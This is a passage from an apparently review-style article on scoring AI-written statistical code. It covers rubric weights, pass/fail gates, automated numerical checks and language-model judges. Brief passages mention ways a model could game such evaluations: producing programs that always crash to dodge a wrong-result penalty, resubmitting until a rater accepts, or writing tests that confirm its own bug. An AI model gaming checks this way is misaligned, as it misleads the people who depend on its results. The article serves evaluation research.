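Song and colleagues acknowledge that they set the weights in advance, and suggest that later studies could derive them with principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of items that varies most between programs. In their data, it would probably give most weight to whether a program crashed. Code quality accounts for half of the available points, but the published standard deviations imply that it contributes at most 13% of the variance in the total. The rest comes from the execution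 and output scores, which both fall to zero when a program crashes. How much an item varies does not show how much harm a fault does, and a rare but serious error would hardly affect the weights.

Other rating forms can also give a high total score to work that fails an essential item. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) calculated how much of the total score a piece of work could keep after failing one essential item and meeting all the others. The average was 95% across 60 expert-written forms for judging AI agents. This is partly due to the forms' length, since any form with 20 equally weighted items gives 95%. More worryingly, 10 of the 48 forms they could check tended to give more weight to the less essential items. However, a language model playing five experts decided which items were essential, and real specialists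 might have chosen differently.

### A wrong answer worth 60%

At the University of Leeds, Nagarkar, Bogachev and Sharoff (2026), in *Can LLM Reasoning Be Trusted?*, gave correctness more weight than the SAS form does. Human markers, including doctoral students in statistics, scored language models' written answers to 50 statistical questions. Each answer got a mark from 0 to 5 for correctness, explanation and reasoning, which counted for 40%, 35% and 25% of the total. An answer with no marks for correctness and full marks for the rest would therefore get

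0.40 × 0 + 0.35 × 5 + 0.25 × 5 = 3 out of 5,

or 60%. These are the average human scores, before and after two of the models received extra training in statistics:

| Model | Correctness | Explanation | Reasoning | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, before | 2.51 | 3.56 | 3.52 | 3.13 |
| LLaMA, after | 3.40 | 3.65 | 3.74 | 3.57 |
| Mistral, before | 2.89 | 3.41 | 3.47 | 3.22 |
| Mistral, after | 4.19 | 4.37 | 4.43 | 4.31 |
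| DeepSeek | 4.26 | 4.53 | 4.62 | 4.44 |

Every model scored lowest on correctness, so every weighted score is higher than the correctness score. Before training, LLaMA scored 50% on correctness but had a weighted score of 63%. It trailed Mistral by 0.38 points on correctness but by only 0.08 on the weighted score, because it got better marks for explanation and reasoning.

A wrong answer would rarely get the full 60%, because a mistake in the result usually comes from a mistake in the method. One answer in the study put a gambler's chance of winning at 0.0519 instead of 0.25, and several of its steps were wrong too. The inverted odds ratio is more dangerous under this kind of scoring, because the rest of the analysis can be faultless. The Leeds weights may suit a statistics course, where a teacher wants to reward a sound method despite an arithmetic slip, but they are much less suitable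 for a user who needs the correct number.

Nagarkar and colleagues report that the markers mostly agreed, and were more consistent on correctness than on explanation and reasoning. These two more subjective judgements make up the other 60% of the total. For some models the markers disagreed significantly, which the researchers call an unsurprising variation in human opinion, and they kept all the scores and averaged them. Averaging across markers can also hide a wrong result. If one marker finds the error and gives 0 for correctness while two others give 5, the average is 3.3. The researchers could have rechecked such answers against the reference solution before averaging.

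### Weighting items by harm

Researchers can give more weight to the items that matter most. *Evaluation of the eOSCE for testing clinical skills* describes a veterinary skills examination in which holding the needle holder correctly was worth 1 point, placing knots beside the wound 2, and keeping everything sterile 3. Larger weights make it harder for high scores on other items to offset a failure on an important one, but don't prevent it. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of AI-built financial spreadsheets, gives the accuracy of the final calculation the largest weight of any criterion, about 10%. A spreadsheet with a wrong final figure and no other fault would still score about 90%.

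Program B would wrongly rank above Program E whatever the weight on item 8, because the SAS form gives 1 point for a wrong result and 0 for a missing one. If item 8 counted for half of the total, for example, Program B would score 56% and Program E 24%.

A large enough penalty can change the order of the programs. Program B has 42 points and Program E has 22, so taking 25 points off B for a wrong result that would mislead a user puts it behind E with 17, while taking off 10 keeps it ahead with 32. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) uses penalties of this kind. In its example, an answer earns 50 out of 60 points and then loses 30 for an undesirable feature, which reduces its score from 83% to 33%.

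The size of a penalty should depend on the harm the error could do. Reversing the direction of an effect should carry a much larger penalty than reporting an estimate with too many decimal places. Researchers need to set the penalties before they see the scores, so that they can't choose penalties that put their preferred model first.

Changing the weights has limits, though. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) compared several ways of weighting and combining the same item judgements and found that none gave consistently better results. It concludes that the design of the items matters more. If no item covers the direction of the effect, changing the weights cannot make the score reflect an error in that direction.

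### Gates and critical items

A gate is a requirement that a program must meet before its other scores count. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) has an example from manufacturing, where an AI agent writes instructions for a cutting machine. If a simulation shows the tool colliding with something or gouging the part, the agent scores zero, however closely the finished shape matches the reference.

Professional tasks without a single numerical answer can have gates too. *KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) tested 16 language models on 223 workplace tasks in which the obvious approach was wrong, such as a salary negotiation where the candidate's rival offer might not exist. Each task had five mandatory criteria and ten others. An answer that failed any mandatory criterion scored zero, and one that met all five got 40% plus up to 60% for the rest. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, passed the gate on 27.9% of tasks.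 On the tasks it failed, it still met about 60% of the second-tier criteria, which covered things like thoroughness and use of the data. An ordinary total would have rewarded these polished answers even though they addressed the wrong problem. But a single language model judged every answer and no human experts attempted the tasks, so the gate may have been stricter than professional practice.

Clinical examiners similarly designate some steps as critical, and a candidate who gets one wrong fails whatever their total score. In the Norwegian nursing examination described in *The Storm Within*, students needed 60% at each station, but failed automatically if they contaminated a sterile needle or gave an injection without checking the patient's identity. The Nigerian contraception training in *Use of Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE)* required 100% of the critical steps and 80%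 of the others.

Tappan, Freeland and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Standard Setting Procedures to Establish Defensible Passing Standards*, compared a single pass mark with separate pass marks for safety items and the rest. Their 48-item checklist assessed physiotherapy students helping a patient to move in bed, and nine judges unanimously called 14 of the items essential for safety. One common method of setting a single pass mark gave 67.8%. With that mark, a student could fail all 14 safety items and still pass, because the other 34 make up 70.8% of the checklist. The separate pass marks were 85.0% for the safety items and 66.1% for the rest.

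When the researchers applied both rules to 92 earlier students, 91 passed with the single mark and 89 with the separate ones. The dangerous combination was possible but rare, since these students averaged 95.9% on safety. In a later group, examiners' overall verdicts followed the safety score, while the total score had no clear effect of its own. The estimates are imprecise because only 12 of the 85 students failed, but they suggest that examiners weren't simply adding up the items.

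### The case against gates

A gate makes the whole decision depend on a few judgements. Suppose a sound program must pass five critical items, and raters have a 5% chance of wrongly failing it on each, independently of the others. The chance that it fails at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%. Adding scores instead lets such mistakes partly cancel out. *Investigating assessment standards and fixed passing marks in dental undergraduate finals* notes that compensatory scoring tends to be more reliable than conjunctive scoring, in which candidates must pass every part.

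*The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components* (Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger, 2015) examines a medical course at Heidelberg in which students had to pass each of three tests. Each test had a reliability above 0.75, but in the paper's statistical model, the kappa between the overall decision and whether students truly met the standard was only 0.49. Only 36% of the students who failed in the model were truly below the standard.

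The low failure rate was probably the main cause of the low kappa, so this result is weaker evidence against gates than it looks. Only 7 of the 147 students failed, and such an uneven split lowers kappa. Requiring students to pass all three tests gave a kappa almost as high as the best single test's, so combining the tests did little harm. Wrong results in AI-written code are much more common than these failures were, at least in the studies that counted them, so there are more real failures for a gate to catch.

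Retakes weakened the Heidelberg rule more. If students could repeat each test twice without learning anything new, more than half of those below the standard would eventually pass. Something similar could happen if researchers let a language model resubmit programs until a rater accepts one.

Gates also discard information about work that fails. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 100 software tasks. For four of the models, only 1.0% to 3.8% of attempts got full marks, so a pass/fail score would have made them look almost the same. With partial credit, their averages ranged from 32.2% to 40.0%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash was clearly ahead of the other three.

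Marking too many items as critical makes this loss worse. In *Mastery Learning Ensures Correct Personal Protective Equipment Use in Simulated Clinical Encounters*, judges marked 19 of 21 steps as critical, which led to a pass mark of 100%. Before training, 3 of 117 doctors passed, although the average score was 73.1%. The strict standard may have been right for doctors treating Covid patients, but the pass rate counted a doctor who missed one step the same as one who missed ten.

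Both objections can be answered. Adding up the items reduces the influence of the correctness judgement, whether it is right or wrong, without making it more reliable. If raters disagree about a critical item, the researchers should get better evidence before applying the gate, for example by having someone recompute the result. They should also keep the list of critical items short and limit it to faults that would make the result unusable.

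Strict requirements can still leave room for partial credit. Vrdoljak and colleagues use gates, which set the score to zero, only for conditions that a project's maintainer would never compromise on, such as leaving the existing tests untouched. Failing other essential requirements, which they call blockers, caps the score at, for example, 60%. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives an answer zero if it gets less than half marks on any essential criterion, but an answer can fall somewhat short on one and still earn credit.

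### Reporting correctness separately

Researchers can also avoid using a total score. AMSTAR 2, a form experts use to rate systematic reviews of medical research, has no overall score because a total could conceal critical flaws, as *Transparency, quality, and statistical consistency of meta-analytic systematic reviews* explains. Raters instead assign a level of confidence, which is low if the review has one critical flaw and critically low if it has two or more.

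Even these levels can hide differences. *Effects of exercise and physical activity on circulating inflammaging- and immunosenescence-related biomarkers* rated 20 of 21 reviews as low or critically low, so readers have to look at the individual items, which the paper publishes, to tell most of the reviews apart.

The three group scores in the SAS study don't isolate correctness. Program B would get 10 out of 15 for output despite its wrong number, while Program E would get 0. Correctness needs its own entry, recorded as right, wrong, or no result.

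### The two programs rescored

| Rule | Program B: inverted odds ratio | Program E: misspelt dataset name |
|---|---|---|
| Add all items | 42 | 22 |
| Item 8 counts for half | 56% | 24% |
| At most 30 points unless the result is right | 30 | 22 |
| Zero unless the result is right | 0 | 0 |
| Zero if the program returns a wrong result | 0 | 22 |
| 25 points off for a misleading result | 17 | 22 |
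| Pass mark of 60%, with a correct result as a critical item | Fail | Fail |
| Separate reporting | Code 22/25, runs, wrong result | Code 22/25, crashes, no result |

The first three rules all leave Program B ahead. The 30-point limit (60% of the total) fails because Program E scores below 30.

Scoring a program zero unless its result is right suits a decision about whether to use the program as it stands, since a program that crashes and one that returns a wrong result are both unusable. But because both get zero, the score can't show which fault is more dangerous. Giving zero only for a wrong result marks that fault as the more dangerous one, but a model could avoid the penalty by producing programs that always crash. A study that uses this rule therefore also needs to report how many programs returned a result.

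The most useful report comparing language models would start with the number of right, wrong and missing results for each model. Average scores for readability and presentation can follow, calculated only from programs with right results. In Maloo's study, this separation showed that the top 12 models differed more in how often they passed the gate than in how well they scored when they did. The share of tasks that passed ranged from 10.8% to 27.9%, while the average score on those tasks ranged from about 72% to 84%.

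All of these rules depend on someone noticing the error. If the raters had missed the inversion, Program B would have scored 50 out of 50, passed every gate and been counted as correct.

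## Checking the numbers directly

Some checks can catch a wrong result without a rater noticing anything. The ones below run roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive.

| Check | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rules applied while the program runs | Joins that multiply rows, filters on values that don't exist | A valid filter for the wrong group |
| 2. Comparison with reference values | Faults that move the result beyond the tolerance | Faults that barely change the number, or that the reference shares |
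| 3. Changes with a predictable effect | Dependence on row order, units or coding | A wrong method applied consistently |
| 4. Simulated data with a known answer | Reversed or biased estimates, intervals that are too narrow | Problems peculiar to the real data |
| 5. Comparison of predictions with real data | Models that don't fit | A wrong causal explanation that fits |
| 6. A second, independent program | One programmer's slips | A misreading that both programmers share |

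### Rules for joins, filters and outputs

An analyst can require that a table still has one row per patient after a join, or that no treatment ends before it starts, and make the program stop if it breaks a rule. Yan and colleagues built a more general version for AI agents, called RADAR. The agent has to submit each step as one of eight kinds of operation, such as loading a table or running a query, and name the tables involved. RADAR records the columns, values and row counts, and compares later steps with these records:

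- **Joins.** RADAR blocks a query that combines two tables without a rule for matching their rows, unless the agent confirms that it wants every combination. This stops two five-row rankings from becoming 25 rows.
- **Filters.** If a query asks for "United States" but the column contains only "USA" and "Canada", RADAR rejects it and returns the real values. It does this only when it has a complete list of the column's values, because a preview can't show that a value is absent.
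- **Outputs.** RADAR checks that the final answer has the declared type and any required files. If a filter or join returns no rows, it issues a warning instead of a rejection, since an empty result can be correct.

Yan's group compared RADAR with DS-STAR, the agent from their audit of failed runs, on the same 1,054 tasks.

| | DS-STAR | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| Silent errors | 405 | 289 |
| Tasks without an answer | 84 | 24 |
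| Silent errors among delivered answers | 41.8% | 28.1% |
| Of which: wrong scope or selection | 17.6% | 15.6% |
| Of which: wrong transformation | 12.4% | 3.7% |
| Of which: all other kinds | 11.8% | 8.8% |

Transformation errors, which include bad joins, fell by more than two thirds. Scope and selection errors hardly fell and make up over half of the remaining errors. RADAR can detect that an age group is missing from a column, but not that the question was about a different age group.

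The checks account for only part of the improvement, because RADAR also searches the source files differently. With the checks switched off, silent errors rose from 289 to 377.

### Comparison with reference values

If researchers have a reference solution, software can compare its numbers with the generated code's output in seconds. *DARE* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this for 100 statistical tasks in R. On one task, a model reported an interval from −136.90 to 435.12, while the reference interval ran from about −34.41 to 170.38. A rater might accept either interval. Even when the models could look up relevant R functions, 378 of 1,000 runs were wrong, 209 of them because of an incorrect numerical or statistical value.

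Reference values can also come from validated estimates. *Trusting your LLM* (Nigenda, Dotter and Burns, 2026) used 35 tasks based on a large US population survey, where a program has to weight each response correctly. Models that could run code got between 75% and 92% of the descriptive tasks right.

The tolerance should reflect the legitimate reasons two results might differ. Two programs that carry out the same calculation should differ only by rounding. In *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026), two independently written programs agreed to within a relative difference of 1.7 × 10⁻¹². Results from different but acceptable methods need a wider tolerance.

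Wide tolerances are risky for odds ratios. If the correct value r is above 1, the reversed value 1/r differs from it by a fraction of

1 − 1/r².

If code reverses the direction of an effect, an odds ratio of r becomes 1/r, which is a relative difference of 1 − 1/r². This difference is 75% when r is 2, but only 31% when r is 1.2. A 50% tolerance, the default that Zhang and colleagues used for treatment effects, would accept the reversal of any odds ratio between 1 and 1.41. Comparing the coefficients (log odds ratios) avoids this problem, because the reversal changes the coefficient's sign, which is always a difference of 200%.

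### Changes with a predictable effect

Without a reference, a tester can change the data in a way that should have a known effect on the result. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. *Not as Sweet by Another Name* (2026) explains that it checks a relationship between outputs, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct output. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes its use on AI-written database queries for which nobody had a correct version.

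These are five possible changes to the chemical-leak data, with the odds ratios that a correct program and Program B would print after each. Before any change, the correct program prints 2.0 and Program B prints 0.5.

| Change | Expected effect | Correct program | Program B | Does B pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the rows | None | 2.0 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Duplicate every row | None on the odds ratio | 2.0 | 0.5 | Yes |
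| Swap the codes for exposed and unexposed | Reciprocal | 0.5 | 2.0 | Yes |
| Code "well" as 2 instead of 0 | None | 2.0 | 2.0 | No |
| Change 10 exposed people from well to ill | Increase | 3.0 | 0.33 | No |

Program B passes the first three tests because it is consistently wrong. The fourth test makes illness (1) the lowest value, which reveals that the program depends on the SAS default. The fifth shows the direction of the effect. Testers should therefore choose changes that target particular errors.

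Shuffling the rows can catch a program that takes each patient's first row as the baseline without sorting by date. Rescaling a variable shows whether a program treats it as a number. If age is converted from years to decades, its coefficient should be ten times as large, but a program that enters each age as a separate category will give the same coefficients as before.

A test that alters the data and checks for an expected effect on the result is valid only if a correct implementation of the method would show that effect. For example, shuffling the rows of a time series can change the result even when the code is correct. *LLM Assisted Coding with Metamorphic Specification Mutation Agent* (2025) used language models to generate tests from permutations and rescaling, and first ran each test on a program known to be correct. Most of the tests were valid, but not all.

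### Simulated data with a known answer

A tester can also simulate a population in which the correct answer is known. This SAS program creates 10,000 people, about half of them exposed. The probability of illness is 0.5 for exposed people and 0.2 for the rest.

```
data sim;
   call streaminit(1);
   do id = 1 to 10000;
      Exposure = rand('bernoulli', 0.5);
      if Exposure = 1 then Y = rand('bernoulli', 0.5);
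      else Y = rand('bernoulli', 0.2);
      output;
   end;
run;
```

The odds of illness are 0.5/0.5 = 1 with exposure and 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 without it, so the true odds ratio is 4. Chance will move the estimate a little. The expected counts are 2,500 ill and 2,500 well among the exposed, and 1,000 ill and 4,000 well among the unexposed. The standard error of the log odds ratio is therefore about

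√(1/2500 + 1/2500 + 1/1000 + 1/4000) ≈ 0.045.

In 95% of such datasets, a correct program will print an odds ratio between 3.66 and 4.37, while Program B will print one between 0.23 and 0.27. Sampling error can't explain a gap that large, so the tester can see that Program B is wrong without knowing anything about the SAS default.

The planted value matters. If the true odds ratio were 1, its reciprocal would also be 1, and Program B would pass.

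With small datasets, a correct estimate can be far from the planted value. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, the two differed by at least 10% in 58 of 100 datasets. So both that benchmark and *Fisher-R1* (2026), which trains AI agents to test hypotheses, use the output of a standard method run on the same data as the answer key.

Repeating the simulation also tests the confidence intervals, which a single estimate cannot do. In 1,000 simulated datasets, about 950 of the 95% intervals should contain the true value. If exposure varies between patients and a patient's two eyes always have the same outcome, a program that treats the two eyes as independent will produce standard errors that are too small by a factor of √2, and only about 834 intervals will contain the true value.

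Simulated data contain only the problems their author thought of. For example, a program that treats a missing-value code of 99 as a real test score will pass if the simulated data contain no 99s.

### Comparing a model's predictions with the data

Language models also write probabilistic programs, which describe how the data might have arisen and let software find plausible values for the unknown quantities. These programs can be free of coding mistakes but assume the wrong distribution for the data. A Poisson model assumes that the variance of a count equals its mean. If patients average 4 hospital visits with a variance of 12, a Poisson program runs normally but greatly understates how much patients differ.

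In June 2026, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration, Not Compilation*, proposed checking such programs by how well they reproduce the data:

1. Fit the model to part of the data and check that the fitting algorithm has settled on an answer.
2. Generate many artificial datasets from the fitted model, and compare their mean, standard deviation, maximum and number of zeros with the real ones. The program fails if fewer than 1% of the artificial datasets have a value as high, or as low, as the real one.
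3. Measure how much probability the model gives to data held back from the fit. The program fails if it scores clearly worse than a reference model.
4. Describe any mismatch to the language model in plain words, without naming a remedy, and let it revise the program up to three times.

For the hospital visits, the artificial datasets would have a standard deviation of about 2, compared with 3.5 in the real data. The feedback would include this difference, and the language model would have to propose a distribution that allows more spread.

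The benchmark has 200 cases covering 14 types of error, and every faulty program runs. The share of these programs that the method detects depends on what is available for comparison.

| Available for comparison | Faulty programs detected |
|---|---|
| Only whether the program runs and returns finite numbers in the right shape | 0% |
| The data, but no other model | 62% |
| The data and a simple standard regression | 68% |
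| The data and the best of several standard models | 78% |
| The data and the correct program | 88% |

The method wrongly flagged about 2% of the correct programs. The 0% in the first row follows from the design. The paper calls this check a unit test, but a good unit test could also compare numbers. In ordinary work nobody has the correct program, so 62% to 78% is the realistic range. Detection was lowest, at 26%, for programs that used the wrong formula to connect the predictors to the outcome, because their predictions often still matched the features the method checks.

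The researchers also had nine language models write programs from scratch. Between 74% and 100% of each model's programs ran, and 15% to 47% of those didn't fit the data properly. For 98 of the faulty programs, written by the seven more capable models, feedback about the mismatch led to a successful repair 84% of the time. The rate was 71% when another language model reviewed the code, 46% when the model that wrote it was told only that something might be wrong, and 36% when the feedback was that all tests had passed. A clean run can therefore do harm if a model treats it as proof that the code is correct. The 84% may be optimistic, because the published method compares each revision with the correct program's score.

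A model can fit well and still give the wrong causal explanation. Suppose that the people in the chemical-leak study differed in age:

| | Exposed: ill / total | Unexposed: ill / total |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 45 / 75 (60%) | 30 / 50 (60%) |
| Younger | 5 / 25 (20%) | 20 / 100 (20%) |
| Everyone | 50 / 100 (50%) | 50 / 150 (33%) |

Exposure makes no difference within either age group, but the overall odds ratio is 2.0 because more of the exposed people were older. A model with exposure as its only predictor would correctly predict that 50% of exposed and 33% of unexposed people from the same population would be ill, and it would pass every step. The only error would be to conclude that the leak had caused the illness.

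If the dataset includes age, adding it would improve the predictions and might expose the omission, but comparing predictions with data can't help if nobody recorded age. A causal mistake, such as including the injection count in the eye regression, can even improve the predictions.

### A second program

Clinical trials often use independent double programming. Two programmers write separate programs from the same data, analysis plan and specifications, then compare the outputs and investigate every difference.

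Gamble, Lewis and colleagues (2023), in *Determining a risk-proportionate approach to the validation of statistical programming*, surveyed 31 UK trials units and found that 24 used independent programming, mostly for the primary outcome. The UK medicines regulator lists independent programming as one of several acceptable methods; another is code review combined with checks against the raw data.

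Double programming is expensive, and the second program is not always independent. *Next Generation QC Workflow Optimization*, a report by Finnemeyer and Phares from a working group of the industry association PHUSE, says that the second programmer usually checks against the first one's results and can end up reverse-engineering them, mistakes included. Both programmers may also misread the specification in the same way. The report recommends keeping full double programming for analyses where errors are both likely and serious, such as complex analyses of whether a drug works.

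A language model could greatly reduce the time needed to write the second program. In *Eliminating QC Programming Duplication Through Claude AI-Assisted Independent Code Generation* (2026), Yan and Zhang, two programmers at the drug company Merck, had Claude rebuild five datasets from a public Alzheimer's trial. The average share of values that matched the validated version ranged from 97.1% to 100% across the datasets. The work took about 84 minutes, more than half of it human review, compared with an estimated three to five days by hand.

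Most mismatches came from unclear specifications, such as how to assign a visit to a scheduled week. The new datasets passed all 13 logical rules that the researchers applied, even though visit numbers in one dataset matched only 90.9% of the time. An automatic code check found that one program was not independent, because it had read the validated dataset to work out how to group small hospitals.

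The study compared Claude's work with validated data, so it doesn't show how often two programs written by the same model would share a mistake. Yan and Zhang warn that such programs would tend to share mistakes, and they keep a human as the independent reviewer.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, measured shared mistakes by repeating the Knight–Leveson experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. On a million test cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

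Adding a second and third program still helped, since single programs failed 387 times on average and majority votes among three failed 131 times. If the programs had failed independently, a vote would have failed less than once in a million cases. Almost all the remaining failures therefore came from mistakes the programs shared, which adding more programs of the same kind won't remove.

### When the check is wrong

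A mismatch may come from an error in the reference rather than in the program. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) notes that any defect in a reference solution can cause correct programs to be classed as faulty and faulty ones as correct. Zhang and colleagues had to correct the recorded direction of the effect in seven of their 100 simulated datasets after finding a bug in the program that generated them. The reference for the eye data also had faults. Someone should therefore investigate mismatches before counting them as errors, especially when several unrelated programs differ from the reference in the same way.

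Sometimes two different results are both defensible. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, a language model came within 0.05 standard deviations of the published effect in 24% of studies and within 0.20 in 50%, and it reached the original conclusion in 80%. In a subset of 82 studies, the model came within 0.05 in 40%, compared with only 28% for human reanalysts. The human rate was low partly because the reanalysts were free to choose their own methods, so a tolerance of 0.05 would have rejected some sound analyses.

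Tests can also repeat the mistake they are supposed to find. A language model that has just written Program B might add a test requiring an odds ratio of 0.5. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) gave five models programming tasks and kept programs with hard-to-detect faults. Tests the models wrote after the faulty code found about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written before any code. Asking the models to reason step by step did not remove the problem. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), only about 3% of the tests models wrote after seeing faulty code exposed the fault.

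Writing down the intended analysis first helps only if that analysis is right. In *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) checked AI-written physics simulations against the equations they were meant to solve. When the model misread the request and got those equations wrong, feedback from the check could introduce the mistake into the code. A person should therefore approve the expected results, ideally before anyone has seen the program's output.

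### Dividing the work

| Question | Who or what answers it | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Does the program run? | Execution | Yes or no |
| Are the numbers right for the planned analysis? | The six checks | Right, wrong or no result |
| Does the method suit the data and the question? | Statisticians | Suitable, unsuitable or disputed, with reasons |
| Does the interpretation follow from the results? | Statisticians, with a subject expert if needed | Yes or no, with reasons |
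| Can a colleague follow the code? | Raters | A separate readability score |

The checks should run first, so that statisticians don't spend time on misspelt dataset names or recomputing odds ratios by hand. But the statisticians should judge the method before they learn whether the number matched, because a match can make a poor method look sound. It would have done so for the four eye analyses that matched the reference despite including the injection count.

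When an expert approves the method but the program's number doesn't match the reference, someone has to find the first step where the two differ. If the program made a defensible choice at that step rather than a mistake, the researchers should add the alternative to the list of accepted answers and recheck every program that made the same choice.

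## Using language models as raters

The human scores in the SAS study took hundreds of hours of expert work, while a language model can score the same programs in minutes. Researchers usually judge the model's scores by how well they match human scores. This is a weak test of whether the model catches silent errors, because it can match people by missing the same ones.

### Programs that look like the reference

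Before language models could act as raters, researchers often used text-similarity metrics, which measure how much of a program's text also appears in a reference solution. In *StatLLM*, Song and colleagues correlated eight of these metrics with the total scores that human raters gave.

| Metric | What it compares | Correlation with human total |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 | Pairs of neighbouring words | 0.367 |
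| ROUGE-L | The longest series of words in the same order | 0.365 |
| ROUGE-1 | Single words | 0.334 |
| ChrF | Short runs of characters | 0.317 |
| METEOR | Single words, with a penalty for scattered matches | 0.243 |
| BLEU | Word sequences of several lengths | 0.243 |
| Jaccard | The set of words each program uses | 0.234 |
| CodeBERTScore | A language model's numerical representation of the code | 0.158 |

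The best statistical model trained to predict the human total from all eight metrics reached a correlation of 0.434 on the quarter of the programs held back for testing, so it explained about 19% of the variation in scores. With about 155 test programs, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from roughly 0.30 to 0.55, and the model's advantage over ROUGE-2 alone is uncertain.

The chemical-leak example shows why similarity is a poor measure of correctness. ROUGE-2 is twice the number of shared word pairs, divided by the total number of pairs in both programs. The reference solution with `event='1'` contains nine pairs if punctuation is ignored.

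| Program | What it prints | Shared pairs | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical to the reference | 2.0 | 9 | 1.00 |
| Misspelt dataset name (Program E) | Nothing, because it crashes | 7 | 0.78 |
| No event named (Program B) | 0.5 | 6 | 0.75 |
| `ref='0'` instead of `event='1'` | 2.0 | 6 | 0.67 |
| `descending` instead of `event='1'` | 2.0 | 5 | 0.59 |

Both correct alternatives score lower than the program that crashes and the one that reverses the odds ratio, because the metric weights every word pair equally.

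### Setting up a model judge

A model judge needs a language model, a prompt containing the rating form and the materials, and a rule for turning the reply into a score. Su and Lease tried a simple version on the SAS data. They gave four models the task, the code and a description of the dataset, and asked for a total from 0 to 50. The prompt described what totals of 0, 25 and 50 meant, and allowed only a number in reply. It included no reference solution, log or printed output, although the human totals depended on all three.

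The models' scores correlated with the human totals at 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.24 for Qwen3 8B, 0.30 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.41 for Qwen3 32B. Adding 128 scored examples to the prompt did not improve any of these correlations. Llama's typical error was 26 points out of 50. The standard deviation of the human totals was 11, so giving every program the average score would have produced a much smaller error.

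Su and Lease's own method, RELISH, trains a small network to predict the score from the language model's internal representation of the text instead of using its written reply. With 321 programs for training, it raised the correlation to 0.557 for Llama, 0.465 for Qwen3 8B and 0.522 for Gemma. These correlations are higher than any of the text-similarity results, although the test programs were different. The typical error was still 9 to 10 points, only slightly better than always guessing the average. The method may also have learned which tasks were hard, because the 200 test programs cannot be made up of complete sets of three per task, and programs for the same task may therefore have been in both the training and test data.

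Even a high correlation with these totals would say little about silent errors, because a judge could do well just by predicting crashes.

Zhou, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation*, built a more elaborate judge called SWE-Judge. It prompts a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, in several ways:

- score the code directly, with or without a reference solution;
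- score it, then reconsider the reasons for the score;
- decide whether it does the same thing as the reference;
- write tests and predict whether the code would pass them;
- list the essential features of the reference and look for them in the code.

For each dataset, the researchers tried all 57 combinations of two or more prompts on ten examples that people had already scored. They kept the combination that best matched the human scores and averaged its results. With so few examples, luck could have played a part in the choice. Still, on three of the four datasets, the chosen combination did better than using every prompt.

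### What human disagreement hides

Zhou and colleagues compared how well SWE-Judge agreed with individual people to how well pairs of people agreed with each other. None of the tasks involved statistical code.

| What people rated | Average kappa between people | Average kappa between people and SWE-Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Short Python programs (CoNaLa) | 0.257 | 0.241 |
| Python code for a card game (Card2Code) | 0.305 | 0.351 |
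| Software repairs | 0.601 | 0.667 |
| Written summaries of code | 0.155 | 0.046 |

The paper concludes that SWE-Judge can reliably replace human raters in judging code generation and repair. For CoNaLa, however, this means only that SWE-Judge agreed with the human raters about as poorly as they agreed with each other.

A simple model shows how little such a match proves. Suppose half of the programs are wrong, each person gives the right verdict on a share *a* of both right and wrong programs, and everyone's mistakes are independent. Then

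kappa between two people = (2a − 1)²,

and for a judge that is right on a share *b*,

kappa between a person and the judge = (2a − 1)(2b − 1).

A kappa of 0.257 between people implies that each is right about 75% of the time, and a kappa of 0.241 between people and the judge implies that the judge is right about 74% of the time. Even a perfect judge would have a kappa of only 0.51 with people, because the people would still make mistakes. CoNaLa's raters used a scale from 0 to 4, so these percentages are only illustrative.

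Kappa can be higher when the judge and the human raters tend to make the same mistakes, such as passing the same reversed odds ratios, even if the judge is no more accurate. When the judge flags a program that the human raters passed, someone therefore needs to check the result against the data. Otherwise, finding an error that the human raters missed counts against the judge.

Combining people's scores removes some of their individual noise, but not the mistakes that most raters share. On CoNaLa, SWE-Judge's ranking of the programs had a Kendall's tau of 0.60 with the combined human scores, which looks far better than a kappa of 0.24.

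The human ratings may also partly explain the poor result for summaries. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, considered using the same ratings but rejected them because Krippendorff's alpha was only about 0.2. They had nine people rate 1,163 other summaries, using a scale with a description for each point. For how fully the summaries covered the code, alpha between people was 0.81 for Java and 0.69 for Python. Alpha between the median human score and OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo was 0.58 for Java and 0.63 for Python. The model and the summaries also differed, so better human ratings may not explain the whole improvement.

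### Judging whether code is right

For code, Crupi and colleagues used test results instead of human opinion as the standard. Eight language models judged 1,405 Java and 1,281 Python functions without seeing a reference solution. The functions came from general software projects, not statistical analyses. GPT-4-turbo was the best judge overall, with these results:

| | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
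| Correct functions it passed | 72% | 46% |
| Wrong functions it passed | 50% | 35% |
| Kappa with test results | 0.21 | 0.10 |

A function that GPT-4-turbo judged correct was only somewhat more likely to be correct than one it judged incorrect. The model is now several generations old, so a current one would probably do better, but how much better on statistical code needs testing.

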